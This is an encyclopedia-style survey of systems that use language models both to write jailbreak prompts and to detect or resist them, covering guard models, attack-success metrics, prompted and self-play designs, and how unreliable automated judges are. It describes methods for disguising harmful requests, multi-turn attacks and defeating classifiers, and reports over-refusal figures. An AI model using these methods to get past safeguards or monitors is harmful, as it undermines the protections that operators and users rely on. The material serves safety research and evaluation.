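# Language models that both write and detect jailbreak prompts

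## Jailbreaks, classifiers and why attack and defence are joined

Some safety systems for language models use one model, or one joint training process, both to write prompts that break a model's safeguards and to recognise or resist such prompts. A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Companies that offer one as an assistant train it to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get the forbidden answer anyway. The model under attack is the target model, and whoever writes the jailbreak is the attacker. In these systems, the attacker is also a language model.

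Jailbreaks are easy to find. Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt security, gathered 445,752 distinct jailbreaks from existing sources, along with 1,094,122 harmless prompts for comparison. But these attacks are already known, and most of the case for joining attack to defence starts from that fact.

### Two kinds of defence

A developer can protect a model against jailbreaks by training it to answer every prompt safely. A model in this role is called a defender, and it usually responds to a jailbreak by refusing. The developer can instead leave the model unchanged and add a second, usually smaller model, called a classifier or guard model, that labels each prompt or answer as harmful or harmless. Hong and colleagues similarly divide defences into prevention and detection.

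A classifier can check the prompt before it reaches the target model, the model's internal activations while it computes, or the answer before the user sees it. If the classifier flags a problem, the user gets a stock apology instead of the answer. Many assistants combine a classifier with a target model trained to refuse harmful requests. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guard models, therefore counts a jailbreak as successful only if the classifier lets the exchange through and the target model still produces something harmful. The second defence adds less protection when both tend to fail on the same prompts.

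Refusing and classifying are different skills, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the other. A model can avoid giving a harmful answer without detecting the jailbreak, if it misreads the prompt and answers a harmless question instead. A refusal is also text for one user and carries no score, so an operator cannot make the model slightly stricter by moving a threshold. It protects only the model that wrote it, while a classifier's label can protect any model that the operator puts behind the classifier.

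Most guard models are themselves language models, so they can generate text as well as classify it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models and found that two, one from NVIDIA and one from IBM, responded to some prompts by writing the harmful content instead of returning a label.

### Measures of success

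Any figure for successful attacks depends on a judge, the model or rule that reads the target's answer and decides whether the attack worked. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the attacker looks for the prompt *P* that maximises

$$\Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(P)}[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R, G) = \mathrm{True}]$$

where *R* is the target's answer and *G* is the harmful goal. The expression is a probability because the same prompt can draw different answers on different tries. The table below works through one invented test with 100 jailbreaks and 900 harmless prompts.

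| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The model or rule that decides whether an attack succeeded | The judge marks 12 of 100 answers as harmful; a careful human reader would mark 9 |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the judge finds that the attack worked | 12 of 100 attempts: 12% |
| Recall | Share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags | 80 of 100: 80% |
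| False positive rate | Share of harmless prompts that the classifier wrongly flags | 45 of 900: 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged prompts that really are harmful | 80 of 125: 64% |
| Over-refusal | A defender's refusal of harmless requests | 18 of 900: 2% |

Attack success rate is easy to misread because it depends heavily on whether you count attempts or requests. Suppose an attack makes ten attempts at each of ten requests, and 12 of the 100 attempts succeed, spread across seven requests. The success rate is 12% per attempt and 70% per request. Hong and colleagues complain that papers report success in incompatible ways, which rules out most comparisons between them.

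Precision depends on how common attacks are. If the same classifier, still with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, screens 100,000 live prompts of which 100 are harmful, it flags 80 real attacks and 4,995 innocent prompts, and precision drops from 64% to under 2%. Many papers also combine precision and recall into a single F1 score, their harmonic mean (71% in the table's example), which therefore also depends on how common attacks are.

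A defence can score well on one measure and badly on another. A classifier that flags nothing has a perfect false positive rate. The Llama Guard models that Young tested, a family that began at Meta, come close to this. They passed 97–99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. A defending model can also fail in the opposite way, by refusing nearly everything. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a report on an attacker model that the company trained, notes that a model that does less is harder to attack, but that this is not useful robustness. An attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of a good defence unless an over-refusal rate is reported with it.

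### Why join the two

Detectors trained on known attacks can miss new ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a small test in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly harmful prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of three kinds of jailbreak that were absent from its training. Young found a comparable drop in Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall accuracy of the ten guard models tested. It judged 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts that were new for the study. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the training data, and may well be right. But the new prompts differed in style as well as in date, and the public ones included ordinary harmless conversations, so the 57-point gap reflects both novelty and difficulty. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points on the same comparison.

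Tests become outdated, as defences do. In *GuardVal*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use the phrase "false safety" for a model that does well on a published benchmark because it has already been exposed to the prompts. They argue that tests should use new prompts written against each model. OpenAI gives saturated tests as one of its reasons for training an attacker.

So a defence continually needs new attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters that its developers retrained as new threats appeared, each time on all the data they had kept. It went through six updates without losing its general ability, and it scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 on three published jailbreak methods whose prompts were not in its training data. The static guard models in the comparison did worse on the new threats, partly because they perform poorly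 on the mixed Chinese and English of the test traffic.

People can supply attacks, but not enough of them. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's early red teaming, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. OpenAI reports that human red teaming still produces useful examples but cannot yield the volume and variety that training requires. (OpenAI is mainly concerned with prompt injection, a close relative of the jailbreak in which the attacker hides an instruction in a web page or file that the model reads.) Even a large supply of attacks arrives too late if attackers and developers take turns. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write that attackers usually probe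 a frozen model, which developers then patch. By then the attackers have tuned their methods to an outdated model, and the patch covers only the weaknesses they found.

Both jobs also draw on the same knowledge, because a model has to preserve what makes a request harmful when disguising it and recognise the same thing under new wording when detecting it. Generating jailbreaks by rewriting harmful requests also saves labelling work. If the original request was harmful and the rewrite keeps its meaning, the new prompt can be labelled harmful without anyone checking it by hand.

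This is the weakest of the arguments, because an attacker and a classifier that share knowledge also share its gaps. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) warned in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that biases from the training data limit both the attacker and the classifier. A model that does not connect a topic with harm will presumably neither write attacks about it nor flag them.

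### A short history

The idea of improving two models by setting them against each other is older than chatbots. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator to produce fake data, such as images, and a discriminator to tell the fakes from real data, comparing the pair to counterfeiters and police. In theory, the game ends when the fakes are perfect and the discriminator gives every item a probability of one half, meaning it can no longer tell fake from real. That suits someone who wants a good generator, but a safety team needs a detector that works. They also note that the generator must not train too far ahead of the discriminator, or it collapses into producing a narrow range of outputs.

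Adversarial training, from the same year, made defence the main goal. An adversarial example is an input with a tiny, deliberate change that makes a model misclassify it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained an image classifier on equal parts ordinary images and images altered to fool it, and kept remaking the altered ones against the current version of the model. On handwritten digits, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the model's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

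Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and *L* for the size of the model's error. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the most damaging change *δ* within a permitted set *S*. The outer minimum is the defence, which adjusts the parameters until even that change does little damage. The best models kept an accuracy of more than 89% on digits and 46% on small photographs against the strongest attacks tested. The formula offers security only against changes inside *S*. For images, *S* can be every change too small to see. The same structure applies to text, but the guarantee does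 not carry over, because a jailbreak may reword a request completely and so *S* has no natural boundary.

Cybersecurity teams also join attack and defence, with people in the roles. *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021) proposed that machine learning adopt cybersecurity's red team, which attacks, its blue team, which defends, and its purple team, which turns the results of attacks into defences.

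Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, used a language model as the red team. One model wrote questions, the target answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The attacker and target were the same 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, under different prompts, while the classifier was a separate 1.4-billion-parameter version trained for the task. The target gave offensive replies to 18,444 of half a million questions, or 3.7%. When they trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the same word. The 2014 generator collapsed in the same way, and attackers that train against a fixed target are still prone to this. These were not strictly jailbreaks, since many of the questions were innocent and the target just answered them badly.

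By 2024 language models were routinely used both to write jailbreak prompts and to detect them. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists a model that writes jailbreaks among the attacks and a second model that filters the target model's output among the defences.

### Degrees of sharing

Systems that bring the two jobs together differ in how much the two sides have in common.

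- **One model, several prompted roles.** Nobody changes the weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine a model's behaviour. Instructions alone turn the model into attacker, target or judge. Zhang and colleagues have one model write the prompts, evaluate the answers and steer the revisions, though the defender it attacks is a different model.
- **One set of weights, trained in both roles.** In Self-RedTeam, the system of Liu and colleagues, a single model learns from attacking and from defending at once.
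- **Separate models, trained against each other.** OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defenders and keeps it apart from the models it releases, so that the attacking skill does not ship with the product.
- **A classifier trained on attacks that a model has written.** Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, built DuoGuard this way, with a generator that produces hard cases for a small classifier.
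- **A generator and a detector on one model's activations.** Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. Li, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *CAVGAN*, train one small network to alter them and another to spot the alteration.

Many systems called "unified" do not use a single model. The subtitle of *CAVGAN* describes unifying jailbreak and defence, but its generator and detector are two networks attached to a third. DuoGuard's generator and classifier are trained together but share no weights. Even Self-RedTeam, which uses the same weights for attacker and defender, uses a separate model as the judge.

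Many of the defenders also refuse jailbreak prompts rather than classify them. Self-RedTeam's defender either answers or declines, and GPT-Red's opponents were rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Of the examples in the list, only DuoGuard and CAVGAN classify the prompt itself, and CAVGAN's detector needs access to the activations of the model it protects. An operator who wants a filter to put in front of another company's model can get one from DuoGuard but not from Self-RedTeam.

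## Prompting one model to write, detect and judge attacks

The simplest of these systems prompt one language model to write a candidate jailbreak, label it as harmful or harmless, and score the target's answer. They don't train the model, so they can run through a company's ordinary paid API. Any information from earlier requests has to be carried in the text that a program copies from one request into the next.

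### GuardVal's three roles

In GuardVal, the changing test that Zhang and colleagues built, one attacker model plays several roles. As Translator, it turns a written safety guideline into a question that a safe model should decline, along with the answer such a model should give. As Generator, it writes a scenario around the question. After the target model answers, the attacker acts as Evaluator, scoring from 0 to 1 how closely the answer resembles the safe one and writing advice for lowering the score. The Generator then revises the scenario, and the rounds continue until the target gives an unsafe answer.

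An optimiser adds to the feedback, but it is a program and not a role for the model. It measures how much the attacker's text changed since the previous round, a number *g*, and keeps two running averages:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The constants *β* set how quickly old rounds fade. The program translates the averages into stock phrases that tell the Generator to change course or to keep refining. The formulas come from Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, but the resemblance is loose. Adam works with a direction of improvement, while *g* measures only the size of a change, so the optimiser can notice that the attacker is repeating itself but not that it is getting warmer. It may still help. Google's Gemini failed for ten rounds to jailbreak itself without the optimiser and succeeded with it, though this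 is one example and not an average over models. (Scale AI has also studied models that jailbreak their own kind.)

Zhang and colleagues had eight models attack one another, and themselves, in ten areas of harm. They rank each model *A* by an "overall safety value":

$$\mathrm{OSV}_A = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\left(R_{B,A} - R_{A,B}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of models and *R* with subscript *B,A* is the average number of rounds *B* needs to jailbreak *A*. A model scores well if other models need many rounds to jailbreak it and it needs few to jailbreak them. On misinformation, GPT-4 scored highest at 15.0 and Vicuna-7B, a small open model, scored lowest at −22.2.

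I would not rely on this ranking. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B sometimes refused to act as Evaluator, which prolonged their attacks and lowered their scores, so a model can score lower on safety for declining to help with a jailbreak. The published misinformation results also look faulty. For seven of the eight attackers, the average number of rounds needed to break GPT-4 matches the average for Llama2-7B, the other top-ranked model, to the decimal, which is very unlikely if the averages come from separate runs.

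Each attacker also judges its own success, so the number of rounds depends on how well it judges attacks as well as how well it writes them. Zhang and colleagues checked the judging on 40 answers they had labelled by hand. GPT-4 agreed with them on 87.5% and Vicuna on 67.5%, where guessing would give about 50%. Vicuna needed 53 rounds in total to break the eight targets on misinformation, and GPT-4 needed 23. Some of Vicuna's extra rounds may have come after it misjudged a successful attack as a failure.

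### Lessons kept in the prompt

Unlike GuardVal, in which only the attacker improves, *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) lets both the attacker and the defender learn. It stores what they learn in prompts, whereas self-play training would store it in the model's weights.

The game starts from 80 jailbreaks that people wrote. The defender answers them, and a judge decides which attacks succeeded. An attack agent, a model working through a task in steps, pairs each failure with a similar success, explains why one worked and the other did not, and uses that explanation to rewrite the failure. A defence agent studies the successes and notes what would have stopped them. It also studies harmless prompts that the defender wrongly refused, then condenses its notes into a single system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads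 before the user's message. GPT-3.5 acted as both agents, so when it was also the defender, one model held every role except judge.

The table gives the average attack success rate over ten kinds of attack and the over-refusal rate on 200 harmless prompts from a collection designed to provoke refusals.

| Defender | Attack success, no defence | Notes on the starting jailbreaks only | After ten rounds | Over-refusal, before and after ten rounds |
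|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40.7% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 32.5% → 55.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.6% | 57.3% | 58.5% | 36.5% → 51.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 64.5% | 55.7% | 50.6% | 37.0% → 53.5% |

The third column gives results from before the attack agent had done anything, when the defence agent had seen only attacks written by people. GPT-3.5 had already made nearly all of its gain by then, which weakens the case for a game. Ten rounds of competition then improved Vicuna by five points and made Mistral slightly worse. Every defender also ended up refusing at least half of the harmless prompts. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, hardly changed, so a researcher who checked helpfulness only with such an exam would have missed this.

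The prompts transfer well between models. Giving one model the system prompt written for another raised the attack success rate by 2.86 points on average. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a fairly static attacker and depends on the quality of the starting prompts.

They also let the defence agent reflect on its own but require the attack agent to learn from examples because, they argue, safety training probably teaches a model why a prompt is dangerous but not how to write a dangerous one. If that is right, a model might recognise even the attacks that work on it.

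### Recognising an attack and resisting it

In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. They gave each of 500 jailbreaks from one automated attack method to five open models twice, once asking whether the request was harmful and once as an ordinary request. The last column below, which I calculated from their figures, answers the question most precisely. Of the attacks that succeeded against each model, it gives the share that the same model had recognised as harmful.

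| Model | Recognised | Resisted | Recognised but complied | Successful attacks that the model recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% | 100% |
| Gemma2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% | over 99% |

A model can often recognise an attack that works on it, and within the Llama and Qwen families the larger model was much better at this. The larger model did not reliably resist more attacks, and Llama-3.1-70B resisted fewer than the smaller Llama model.

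All 500 prompts in the test were harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100%. The table gives no false positive rate. A defence built on the same ability still let the models answer maths problems and exam questions, so they do not flag everything. It is unknown how they treat harmless prompts that look suspicious.

Ding and colleagues examined models' activations to explain why a model complies with a request it can identify as harmful. Plain harmful requests and harmless ones formed separate groups. Jailbreaks moved towards the harmless group, and adding an instruction to classify the prompt moved them back. The words that most influenced the output also changed. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma2, the top 15 covered 16% of the original harmful request when the model was answering and 33% when it was classifying. On this account, the model complies because it processes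 the prompt differently when answering than when classifying. *SpecCloak* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that points to a different mechanism, in which some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model's internal judgement of harm stays the same. Each explanation could hold for different attacks.

#### Making the model check first

SAGE, the defence that Ding and colleagues based on the gap, is a fixed instruction placed before every request. It tells the model to look for harmful content, then to break the request into parts and look for harm inside an innocent-seeming task, and only then to refuse or help. The model does this in one pass without writing out its reasoning. Across seven attack methods, average attack success fell from 74% to 5% for Gemma2, from 67% to 1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57% to 1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

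Those percentages come from a crude judge, which counts an attack as successful whenever the answer contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. SAGE tells the model to refuse with a phrase on that list. When the researchers removed this half of the instruction, the judge counted 86% of attempts as successful for one attack on Gemma2, but GPT-4o gave the same answers an average rating of 1.16, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The model had mostly stopped helping, but without using a listed phrase. The defence also works by GPT-4o's ratings, which fell from 3.2–4.0 to 1.06–1.28 when it was added. Its effect on over-refusal is still unclear, because the helpfulness tests were general exams and chat questions, and tests of that kind missed the problem in the adversarial game.

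#### A detecting copy beside the answering copy

An earlier design, *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), runs two copies of the target model at once. One copy answers the prompt while the other only checks it, and the system holds back the answer until the checking copy reports no problem. The check rarely causes a delay because the checking copy only has to output "No" when it finds no problem. In three of the four versions tested, more than 95% of normal prompts had no delay.

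When one copy of GPT-4 answered prompts and another checked them, the average success rate of ten attacks fell from about 32% to 5%, and the share of 805 normal prompts that received an answer fell from 97.3% to 94.6%. The result for GPT-3.5 depended on how the researchers worded the check. When they asked it to point out the part of the prompt that broke its rules, the checking copy missed more attacks than succeeded against the answering copy on nine of the ten methods, and tied on the tenth. On one collection of jailbreaks from the internet, the checking copy missed 98%, while 26% succeeded against the answering copy. When they asked it to summarise the user's intention first, the checking copy did better than the answering copy on eight methods.

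So a model can be better at recognising harmful prompts than at resisting them, or worse. Even GPT-4, with either wording, was worse at detecting harmful requests in Bengali than at declining them. I take Ding's figures as good evidence that several models had an unused ability to detect one kind of attack, but weak evidence that detection is generally easier than resistance. Wang and colleagues recommend a dedicated detection model over a second copy of the target, partly because of cost.

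### Errors that the roles share

An attacker and a classifier that share knowledge also share its gaps. If the same model is also the judge, it can miss an unfamiliar harm a third time by calling the answer harmless. The test then reports a low attack success rate, and readers cannot tell from the report whether the system is actually safe.

A hypothetical example shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts face two checks, each of which misses 10%. If the misses are independent, 10 prompts get past both checks, or 1%. If both checks miss the same prompts, 100 get through, or 10%, and the second check has added nothing. A third check would cut the independent case to a single prompt and leave the other at 100. For cases in between, the share that passes two checks is

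$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the miss rate of each check and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) supplies plausible values for *ρ*. Two judges that researchers trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the random seed, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. Different models averaged 0.24. Put into the example, these values let 42 to 45 prompts past two sibling judges and 32 past two unrelated ones. Using a different model helps, then, but it gets nowhere near the 10 prompts that independence would promise. (These judges rated general answers, so the correlations for jailbreaks may differ.)

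SelfDefend's results give a rough measure of how often two copies of GPT-4, one answering prompts and one checking them, fail on the same jailbreaks. One of the attacks uses a second model to rewrite a prompt after each failure. Of 100 such prompts, 33 worked on the answering copy and the checking copy missed 11. Ten of the 11 missed prompts also worked on the answering copy, compared with the three or four expected if the copies failed independently. For the Bengali prompts, the failures were almost independent, with 1.2% of prompts getting past both copies compared with an expected 1.1%. Copies with the same weights therefore don't always make the same mistakes, and the amount of overlap depends on the attack.

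Adding more judges is a common remedy, and it buys less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

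$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models in the panel were wrong together on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Their unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time, and the panel did no better than its best member. This was a language task, not a safety test, but asking one model for three opinions is unlikely to produce more independent judgments than asking nine models.

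*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge model overrates models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own family, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer.

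### How far judges agree with people

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five attack methods on four target models with 200 harmful requests, then had graduate students and several automatic judges score the answers. I calculated the averages below from their results, over all 20 combinations of attack and model.

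| Judge | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human raters | 11.1% |
| Matching refusal phrases | 70.0% |
| Llama Guard | 39.4% |
| GPT-4 with scoring instructions | 38.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | 35.9% |
| StrongREJECT, a detailed scoring guide | 21.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 2.0% |

Phrase matching, which produced the main figures for both SAGE and SelfDefend, is the worst of them. GPT-4 overestimates by 27 points against a strict human standard, which counts an answer only if it is relevant, detailed and correct. Many answers that sound harmful contain nothing usable. Liu, Li and colleagues reduced the error by giving the judge a reference that lists what a full answer must contain. This lowered the figure from GPT-5-mini, their judge, from 18.5% to 9.7%.

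Other raters use different standards. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels, raters could count instructions as harmful if the model had tried to comply, even if the instructions would fail in practice. The judges' accuracy was still close to chance. On undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on only 45% of answers from one target model and 58% from another. But in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured 90% accuracy for the same classifier on 596 human-labeled answers.

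The two results are less contradictory than they look. Gao used a collection built to validate that same classifier. In the coin-flip study, people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already called harmful, and they agreed with that judge on 22% of them. This selection leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right and keeps the confusing cases. "Near chance" therefore describes performance on hard cases, not on everything a judge sees. But an attacker that searches for a high score will end up at those hard cases.

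General models that judge from instructions alone, as in single-model systems, vary even more. Gao found that three small ones were usually right when they called an answer harmful (81% to 94% precision), but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. Gao did not tune the instructions, so better wording might help. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), three judges had F1 scores of 86%, 66% and 62% against labels that two security researchers had agreed on.

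Stronger judges can match people on easier material. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with two human raters on 82.3% and 81.2% of 288 answers, while the raters agreed with each other on only 76.0%. But that attack weakens the model through further training and doesn't disguise the request, which probably makes the answers easier to read. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) tested a jailbreak that produces long scholarly answers. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed closely with one another but all overestimated its success, by about 25 points when the target was GPT-5, so agreement between judges is poor evidence that they are right. The coin-flip study also found that when all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one was far less accurate than usual, falling to 17% in one case.

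Some evidence supports letting a model judge itself. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a defender to commit to a verdict on each conversation, and its verdicts agreed with those of outside judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another. The judges agreed only moderately, so this is a low standard, and the comparison cannot rule out a mistake that the defender and the judges all share.

Judge errors distort measured attack success rates most when the defence is strong. *ATTCK-R* estimates that its judge counts about 12% of failed attacks as successes and misses about 15% of successful ones. If 60% of attacks truly succeed, the measured rate would be about 56%. If only 1% succeed, it would be nearly 13%, and almost all of the counted successes would be judge errors.

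## Training one set of weights as attacker and defender

Self-play changes the model's weights, whereas the prompted systems changed only its instructions. The same language model writes jailbreaks and tries to answer them safely, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights after each batch of rounds. Because the model learns from the judge's verdicts, training reinforces any kind of harmful answer that the judge misclassifies as harmless.

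### One round, from seed to update

In Self-RedTeam, the system of Liu and colleagues, a round goes like this:

1. The system picks a seed, which is a plainly worded request. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful. The other half are harmless requests in a similar form, such as one for a program that reads public government files, where the harmful version would delete them.
2. In the attacker role, the model rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become a disguised request with the same aim, and a harmless one should come to look suspicious while staying harmless.
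3. In the defender role, the same model receives the rewritten prompt without the seed and answers it.
4. The judge, a separate 7-billion-parameter guard model called WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. A formula turns those three labels into a reward for each role.
6. The update makes the attacks and answers that earned more than usual for their role more likely, and the others less likely. Both sets of changes go into the same weights.

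For half the seeds, the system skips the second step, so the defender also trains on plain requests. The model writes a private plan before each move. The opponent sees only the finished prompt or answer, and the judge ignores the plan.

The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses them for answering harmful prompts or refusing harmless ones. This part of the game is zero-sum because the attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. Liu and colleagues write the sizes of the two rewards as variables, so the table counts each as one point.

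| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender's answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless, and not a refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0 | 0 |

On an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refused everything would average 1 point, and one that complied with everything would average 0. Only a defender that could tell the two kinds apart would average 2. Without the harmless seeds, refusing everything would be a perfect strategy.

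None of the three labels, however, measures the quality of an answer, so a garbled reply to a harmless prompt can earn the full 2 points. The attacker gets a bonus when the judge, WildGuard, gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed. This stops the attacker from winning by changing the subject, but it also makes the attacker lose points for a disguise good enough to fool the judge. Training therefore favours attacks that the defender misses and WildGuard still recognises, and neither role gets much practice with prompts that the judge mislabels.

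Because one set of weights learns from opposite rewards, the system compares each result with the average for the same role:

$$\hat A_P=\frac{A_P-\operatorname{mean}(A_P)}{\operatorname{std}(A_P)+\epsilon},\qquad P\in\{\text{attacker},\text{defender}\}$$

Here *A* is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If both roles shared one average, a defender that won most rounds would leave nearly every attack below that average, and the model would learn to attack less instead of learning which attacks work best. Liu and colleagues found the separate averages critical. They also mix in ordinary training on 30,000 harmless prompts that the original model answered, to keep the model good at conversation.

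### What Self-RedTeam gained

Liu and colleagues trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and an "abliterated" copy of that Llama, altered to remove its tendency to refuse. They tested the models on eleven fixed collections of prompts and three automated attack methods that adapt to the model. In the abstract, they report cutting attack success by up to 95%. This matches Llama-3.1-8B's result on plain harmful requests in one collection, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, but disguised requests were much harder to defend against.

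The table below compares three versions of each model: the original, one trained only as a defender on a fixed set of prompts, and the self-play version. The last two were also trained on the ordinary conversation examples. The first two columns give attack success rates on two collections of jailbreaks, and the last column gives over-refusal on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

| Model | WildJailbreak: original / defender only / self-play | HarmBench: original / defender only / self-play | Over-refusal: original / defender only / self-play |
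|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% / 65.5% / 53.9% | 26.5% / 19.3% / 17.8% | 0.8% / 1.5% / 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% / 56.6% / 48.9% | 27.8% / 15.9% / 16.1% | 0.8% / 0.8% / 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% / 50.5% / 37.2% | 13.1% / 8.4% / 6.4% | 0.8% / 1.2% / 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% / 25.9% / 21.4% | 25.9% / 13.7% / 14.4% | 1.6% / 5.9% / 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 99.1% / 43.2% / 24.0% | 65.4% / 26.0% / 22.1% | 0.8% / 10.6% / 19.4% |

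For the ordinary Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, most of the improvement came from defender training alone. Of the paper's nine measures of safety on harmful prompts, self-play beat defender-only training on eight for Qwen2.5-3B, seven each for Qwen2.5-14B and the abliterated Llama, three for Qwen2.5-7B and two for the ordinary Llama. The ablation in the main text uses Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models on which self-play did well. Self-play did better on WildJailbreak for all five models, but the seeds also came from WildJailbreak, so the attacker had trained on closely related material. Self-play also raised over-refusal more than defender-only training did in all five models, so some of its advantage may come from extra caution.

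The results against adaptive attacks were less convincing. Liu and colleagues ran these attacks on the three Qwen models. One method, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation, still succeeded on 62%, 80% and 66% of requests after self-play, down from 88%, 88% and 76%. The average relative reduction was larger for the two single-prompt methods, perhaps because the game trains the defender on single prompts.

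#### More varied attacks

When a team trains an attacker against a fixed target, it tends to find one trick and repeat it, as Perez and colleagues saw in 2022. Self-play should prevent this, because the defender learns to resist the trick and the attacker is no longer rewarded for it. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a second attacker against a frozen defender. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured by how much they differed in meaning. GPT-4o then sorted about 250 attacks from each system into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the frozen defender used its most common tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, compared with 29.8% for the self-play attacker.

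They convert each spread of tactics into an effective number, $2^H$, where *H* is the entropy of the distribution. If an attacker used four tactics equally often, the number would be 4. It was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the lone attacker, so self-play used a wider range of tactics but still only a small part of the list. Self-play increased diversity of meaning by only about 4% over the untrained model, which suggests that it mainly prevents the collapse.

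#### What the planning text does

How much the private plan helps depends on the model. When Liu and colleagues removed it from the basic self-play system, Llama refused 47.2% of the disguised harmless prompts, up from 14.8%. Qwen2.5-14B refused only slightly more, 5.2% compared with 4.5%, and attack success on WildJailbreak rose only from 27.2% to 30.8%.

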